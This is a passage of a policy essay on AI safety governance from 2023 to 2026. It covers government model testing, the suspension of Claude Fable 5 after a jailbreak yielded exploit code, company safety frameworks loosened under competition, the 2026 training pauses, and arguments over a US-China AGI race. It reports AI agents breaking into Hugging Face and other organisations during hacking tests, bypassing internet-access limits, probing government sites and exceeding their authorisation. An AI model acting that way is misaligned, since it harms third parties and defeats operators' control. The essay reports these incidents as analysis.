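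Keegan McBride, a policy analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, expected more of this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. British testing of American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, the race is already limiting cooperation between close allies. But one refusal is weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

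Some of the reaction was about safety. Miles Brundage, who thinks AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". A month earlier, AISI's testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

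The American government cannot make companies submit to testing either. It invites them to take part, as TNW's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* explains, and the June order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing or permit requirement. President Biden went somewhat further in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

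### Secrets on the government's side

Governments also hold information that companies need. Under the June order, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for which models the order covers are both classified. Developers learn about them only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training models to do well on them and gives attackers no information, but developers who don't know the threshold cannot plan for it.

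Staff with security clearances could bridge part of this gap, but American clearances generally require citizenship. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the person best able to fix a weakness may not be allowed to hear about it.

The White House also decided not to publish the wider framework for testing, which sets out how companies take part and how the government protects what they share. Only companies that choose to join will know the details, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether the tests are thorough or whether officials treat competitors equally. Keeping the framework secret is also harder to justify than keeping a test secret, because the order does not require the framework to be classified.

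### Staff, money and changes of government

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, although it is responsible for a much larger industry. Pay is also a problem. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, while AI companies advertised research jobs at around $300,000 and up, plus shares. Britain has let AISI pay some technical staff far more than normal civil service rates, but AISI still cannot match what the companies offer.

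The tests quickly become too easy for new models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's standard set on every attempt, so the set could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. An institute has to keep hiring people who can write harder tasks, and the companies want to hire the same people.

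CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In November ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

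The centre still published some guidance. With the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By then it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Such practices are useful to developers, but the public cannot learn from them how any particular model performed.

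Companies have to expect further changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many of them promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company that shares embarrassing results with a friendly administration cannot be sure who will read them in two years, a difficulty Jervis also saw in promises between states.

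### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for nearly three weeks

The US government caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 by using its powers over exports. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using either model, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

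The order cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in the company, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension did little to keep these capabilities from attackers, who could get them from other models.

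Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

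Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw look minor. Officials may also have worried about what else the technique could unlock. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said only that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggested a licence, but Trump's order, signed ten days before the suspension, said its testing provisions did not authorise a licensing system.

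The government could stop a product after release, even though it could not require a test beforehand. It did this with an order based on nationality, which suited a race with other countries better than a safety problem. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital was shut out.

The suspension gives companies conflicting incentives. Working closely with CAISI helped get this order lifted, and doing so before a launch could help prevent another. But researchers who find a weakness may hesitate to write it down if a report can lead to a product being withdrawn within days. Anthropic publicly committed to more cooperation, promising the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, computing power for their research and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

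Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposed scale, the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. An agreed scale could make official decisions more predictable, though the companies writing it have a reason to set a high threshold for action. Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

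### What the European Union can demand

The European Union (EU) has the legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

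The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses access or breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

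These powers still do not amount to pre-deployment testing, because a developer must do its own tests but doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The duties also apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market, so a company can avoid them for a while by launching elsewhere first, if it is willing to lose European customers.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had to negotiate for access. TNW reported that it began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks with Anthropic, but still did not have Mythos 5.1. The case is weak evidence of how well the AI Act works, because the Commission holds the enforcement powers and ENISA, like AISI, relied on the company's consent.

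## What competition did to companies' safety rules, 2023 to 2026

American and British officials cannot force a company to let them test a model before its release, so safety depends heavily on the rules that companies set for themselves. Anthropic published the first such rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Typically, a company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for a model that has them. Companies can rewrite their rules at any time, so if competition weakens safety, the effect should appear in the revisions.

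### Short leads and the price of delay

A frontier developer pays for chips and researchers with money from customers and investors, who tend to favour the company with the best model. Many business customers can switch suppliers easily. A company that spends three extra months on safeguards may lose customers to a rival that didn't, and so have less money for its next model.

The leading AI model is usually overtaken within months. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one index and records how long each model stays at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for longer than 98 days.

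A company's lead can last much longer than a model's, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous one in first place. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was then passed by OpenAI's o1, which led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's models also held first place from April to November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them. Some changes at the top were smaller than the margin of error. In June 2026 the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0.

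With gaps that small, even a brief delay can matter. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-week pause sets a company back roughly half a point, and a 30-day wait a little over one. Open-weight models add to the pressure, since the best of them have been only about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. But these figures probably overstate how much a company loses by waiting, because it can continue its research while it holds back a release, and customers also care about price and reliability.

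### Why care can pay

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Askell and colleagues pointed to customers and lawsuits, but companies also risk losing researchers who worry about safety and can work elsewhere.

How well these pressures work depends on who gets hurt. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and perhaps leaves. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may never have heard of the company, and its sales may not suffer until the disaster happens. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay compensation for that, so lawsuits don't help much either. The market will probably be better at removing faults that customers notice than at preventing dangers to the public as a whole.

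Many experts expect the harmful effect of competition to be large. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. Competition between developers or states came joint first for severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if organisations carried on as they were, and a chance below 10 per cent with practical safety measures. These are opinions about the future, however. The survey's description of the risk also already included the idea that competition leads to unsafe releases, so the experts were rating how bad that would be more than whether it happens.

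Grey and Segerie (2025) also say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competition makes other AI risks worse, because it pushes companies to release systems before testing them adequately. They cite a 2025 scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, in which none of seven companies scored above a D for planning how to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Competition is one possible reason for these low grades. Another is that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so a company with no rivals might have scored as badly.

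### Less time for testing

Complaints about rushed testing grew in the spring of 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers days instead of months, and The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety rules it issued that April, OpenAI gave a technical reason for changing how it tested models. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without much new training, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because OpenAI chooses how often to release models, and a short lead over competitors gives it a reason to release them often.

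The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The company may well have been right, since Epoch gave GPT-4.1 a score of 137.5 and o1, already on sale for months, a score of 142.7. But OpenAI itself decided whether its promise applied. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, objected that companies used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing tests of powerful new models, and that other reports had come out months late.

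Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training). Under the framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below the danger thresholds normally needs no new safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. This saves time when fine-tuning changes little, but testing is one of the main ways to find out how much a model has changed. Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated its rules, which no law strictly required.

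Anthropic had also reduced the frequency of its main tests in October 2024, from every three months to every six (Anthropic, 2026), but for a different reason. It had finished one round three days late and thought the extra time had improved the results, so it wanted to avoid rushed work.

OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence on whether competition shortened its tests. Investigators could compare the time testers asked for with the time they got, and check whether the difference grew when a rival was about to release a model. Without those records, competition is a plausible explanation for the shorter tests, but so are better automation and smaller, more frequent updates.

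### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also dealt with competition directly. It sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High for those that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier and Critical for those that could open new ones. OpenAI promised not to release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also required safeguards during development and said it would stop development until it had specified them.

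The company then described an exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before doing so, it would have to:

- confirm rigorously that a rival had done this;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
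- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If attackers can already get the help they want from another company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by blocking them, but its safeguards still cost money and hinder honest users.

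Critics saw the clause as an admission that competition was driving OpenAI's decisions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. But the conditions would stop OpenAI from simply copying a reckless competitor, and OpenAI said the last one was meant to "avoid a race to the bottom".

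The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because small increases by several companies can add up to a large one. Suppose one careless release creates 10 units of risk, and five other companies each relax their safeguards enough to add half a unit. Each can fairly call its own contribution small, at 5 per cent or less of the risk already there, but together they raise the total by 25 per cent. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the increase was acceptable, when it had a commercial reason to say yes.

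Competition is the best explanation for this clause, because OpenAI wrote it for a situation in which a rival takes more risk. The clause permits an adjustment but does not require one. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see if it uses the clause, and could then check whether the rival's safeguards were as poor as OpenAI claimed.

Competition is a less convincing explanation for another change in the same update. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whose organisation helps people detect AI fakes, wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". OpenAI had written in the framework that the rules covered only severe harm and that persuasion did not meet the criteria.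 An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation agreed with the decision and said that persuasion was hard to measure before release. OpenAI could have changed its mind about which risks the rules should cover without any pressure from rivals.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic went further than most companies by promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with two lists, one of what it will do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the measures on the second list: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

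Anthropic promises to keep its existing defences against theft, but it now presents the stronger standard needed to stop government-backed thieves as a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic said it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

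Anthropic will still delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in two circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that case and it cannot. The first condition may rarely apply, because leads have been short. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant rival, and one secretive or careless company would keep it from being met.

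The old pledge was also less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, although Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. In 2026, Anthropic switched from strong requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless to weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

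Williams and Freund describe a second reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had passed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this. The rewrite changed that threshold from a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company to one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

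A suspicious reader could say that Anthropic moved the threshold just as it was about to cross it. In the company's defence, it openly described its difficulty and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model below the threshold. Minutes of its discussions from early 2026 would help settle this if they showed whether executives were more worried about measuring the threshold badly or about the consequences of passing it.

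Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy. They still think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also think governments would have believed the warning sent by a real pause, because pausing would have been costly. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise it would not keep.

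Williams and Freund also gave Anthropic credit for what it added. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals that people can use to judge its progress. But Anthropic still sets the goals and mostly assesses its own work. Williams and Freund thought it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety, and that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation.

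Competition is the main explanation here too, since Anthropic gave it as the reason. The lack of regulation also played a part. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, did not expect sufficient regulation. If governments imposed the stronger standards on every developer and Anthropic still resisted them, its argument about rivals would look like an excuse.

### The pauses of 2026

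Within months, both companies were holding back work. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

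| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models by trial and error to prepare them for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
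| Meta | The launch of a Muse model | A delay made public by 15 September |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

The best explanation for OpenAI's August pauses, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026), is the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Publicity may have added to the pressure, because OpenAI had little chance of dealing with the matter quietly.

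OpenAI's own rules may also have contributed. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out the model reaching the Critical level, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. The 2025 framework called for roughly this. The pause is the best evidence from this period that a voluntary rule can slow a company down, though the rule's effect cannot be separated from that of the break-in a few weeks earlier.

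Anthropic announced its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), six months after it had dropped the pledge. It did not have to pause, but it had clarified in April that it could whenever it saw fit. An incident is again the most likely cause. OpenAI's pause may also have made the decision easier, because pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its main rival is slowing down too. Company records showing that Anthropic decided before it heard of OpenAI's pause would be evidence against this second explanation.

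The reason for OpenAI's second pause is less clear. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. If the first account is right, a smaller incident than the July break-in led to a broader pause, which suggests that OpenAI had become more worried since July. If the second is right, fear of the government's reaction may have mattered more. A dated record of who asked for the pause and why would help show which account is right.

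OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Businesses would not want such an agent in their systems, and OpenAI could be liable for any damage it caused. A model that obeyed its customers perfectly but was dangerous to everyone else would be a stronger test of the company's caution.

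The evidence about Meta is thin. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company delayed launching its Muse AI because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need the joint slowdown other executives were proposing, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful enough already. Test results from before and after the delay would show whether Meta fixed a dangerous fault or just needed more time to finish the product.

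No American law required any of these pauses, though breaking into other people's computers can lead to prosecution and lawsuits. Competition doesn't explain the pauses well either, since each one gave rivals a chance to catch up, but it may explain why the August pauses were short. By Epoch's measure of progress, a two-week pause sets a company back about half a point, which a leading company can tolerate. A six-month pause would set it back seven points.

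OpenAI has ended its August pauses, resuming its largest training run on 28 August and beginning to release Astra on 3 September. It said it would end the September pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and no restart had been reported by early October. OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If it resumes soon after a rival takes a clear lead, without showing that its agents now stay within their limits, there will be good reason to suspect that competition influenced the decision.

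## The argument over whether a state should race, 2024 to 2026

The companies that held back work in 2026 did so voluntarily, and mostly for a few weeks. Since 2024, people in Washington had been arguing over the bigger question of whether the United States should try to build the most powerful AI before China does, and whether the government should lead the attempt.

### The case for racing

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the coming decade of AI. He expected superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that those who have it will "wield complete dominance over those who don't." In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like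 program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The argument assumes that such AI will soon be possible and that the first country to control it will gain enough of an advantage to impose its will on everyone else. That country could run enormous numbers of AI workers, use them to speed up its science and industry, and turn that into military power. The argument also assumes that China will not stop, so American restraint would only let China win. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could then keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

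He also responded to safety concerns by arguing that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives this some support, since a leader with a wider gap can take more precautions. Researchers may also learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful models than weak ones, and could use the powerful models as assistants.

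### What a decisive advantage would provoke

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, and say this is the best reason not to race. If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, China would have as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war.

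Without better security, Chinese spies could steal the work and erase the American lead, but better security would give China more reason to attack. The United States would be safe from attack if China had not noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. The United States could try to hide the project, though the huge data centres it would need would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but a race that close would not leave time for safety.

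The risk of war depends on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself might cause similar alarm. Disbelief makes war less likely, but leaders who don't believe in superintelligence also won't take precautions against losing control of it.

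A decisive advantage would also have to come quickly, because China could stay roughly level if AI improved gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a sudden leap might happen. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who chaired the national AI commission, and Wang co-founded an AI data company. In their example, AI systems take over AI research and make it ten times faster, so a decade of progress takes one year.

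At that speed, developers would make nearly six years of ordinary progress in seven months, the average lead Epoch found for American models over Chinese ones, so even a short lead might be decisive. But safety research would fall behind unless AI sped it up just as much, because a project that normally takes a year would have to be finished in about five weeks.

The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is inside the United States. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. A coup would be far easier, and voters would have had no say in a project built quickly and in secret. This danger could arise even if the AI were far too weak to dominate the world, because a coup from inside a government takes less force than defeating a foreign army.

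### How much trust restraint needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma and then change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman say the game is a trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt. The table shows one state's payoffs and how confident it must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice for it too.

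| | Racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed | No level is enough | No level is enough, though the choices tie at 100% | Above 11% |

In the last column, if p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9. (Katzke and Futerman's own table is ambiguous about which player gets which payoff, and this is the reading that fits their text.) They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. But that result depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If it were only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the rival would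 hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and from 4 to 3 when one races alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but the two choices tie against a careful rival, and racing is still better against a racing rival. A government with any doubt that its rival will be careful would therefore race. The two authors warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but this problem comes from the order of the payoffs, which they stand by.

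Their case therefore depends on changing what the rival does. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and that inspections and sanctions can make racing less attractive. If penalties reduced the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it chooses to build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

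Under such an agreement, inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden project. Vaynman and Volpe doubted that this was possible for AI in general. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about recognising a superintelligence project, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would be separate from the civilian economy until it was finished. Their first reason is sound for now, though more efficient training could weaken it. Their second is doubtful, because frontier developers build their most powerful models for ordinary customers, so an inspector could find the data centre and still not know whether the next model was a commercial product or a bid for dominance.

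### What a lead is worth

A small lead may not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Advancing the frontier may also be harder than catching up, since a follower can distil the leader's models or steal them. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level would keep out a well-resourced state that had made the theft a priority.

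Supporters of racing can reply that self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a large one before anyone could steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid change would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage. That is a good answer for someone who thinks control is difficult, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the safety problem is mostly solved.

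Aschenbrenner's plan also needs a government that races until the critical moment and then slows down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why this matters with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's abilities stay within the range the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the AI is about to leave that range, but this is useless if the developer can't stop. Racing also leaves less time to learn, because if it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

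Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would slow down, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants dominance in AI and, they say, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. That judgment is a little harsh, since the administration's own action plan supported research on reliability. But giving up part of a lead over China would be much harder politically than funding research. The government would also need to know how long its lead was. If it believed it was seven months ahead and spent four of them on safety, but had overestimated its lead by three months, it would end up level with China.

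Even perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers. Its owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could attack, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that societies deal with such problems through laws, treaties and public debate, which are slow and would be harder in a secret race.

### Whether China is racing

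There isn't much evidence for the racers' premise about China, which is easier to check than their premises about superintelligence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that nobody was yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues took a similar view in October 2026. They saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and noted that Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports.

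They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race and now calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That goes too far if it means there is no contest, since several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. But a company's ambition is different from a government crash programme. China could have a secret programme, though Katzke and Futerman's point about data centres suggests a large one would be hard to hide. If China isn't racing, an American Manhattan Project could lead it to start.

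Rendall and colleagues would rather see the United States give away solutions to safety problems, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, Washington told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes AI more obedient also makes it a better product and weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more useful. Stafford and colleagues had found that partial safety advances of this kind can lead rivals to take more risks.

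### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a race would be disastrous, but they doubt that promises would prevent it, because they expect militaries to want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid. They also oppose a Manhattan Project, which they imagine as a compound in the American desert. They argue that satellites would spot it, that China would respond before it succeeded, and that many of the best researchers to staff it would be Chinese citizens.

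They propose deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project. They set out an escalation ladder:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and learn about the project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training, or steal the model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
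4. Missiles or other weapons destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already true of the great powers, because AI projects are hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot.

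Deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can do something about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions of stability and cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These attacks show that states are willing to sabotage a dangerous project, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage works, since North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

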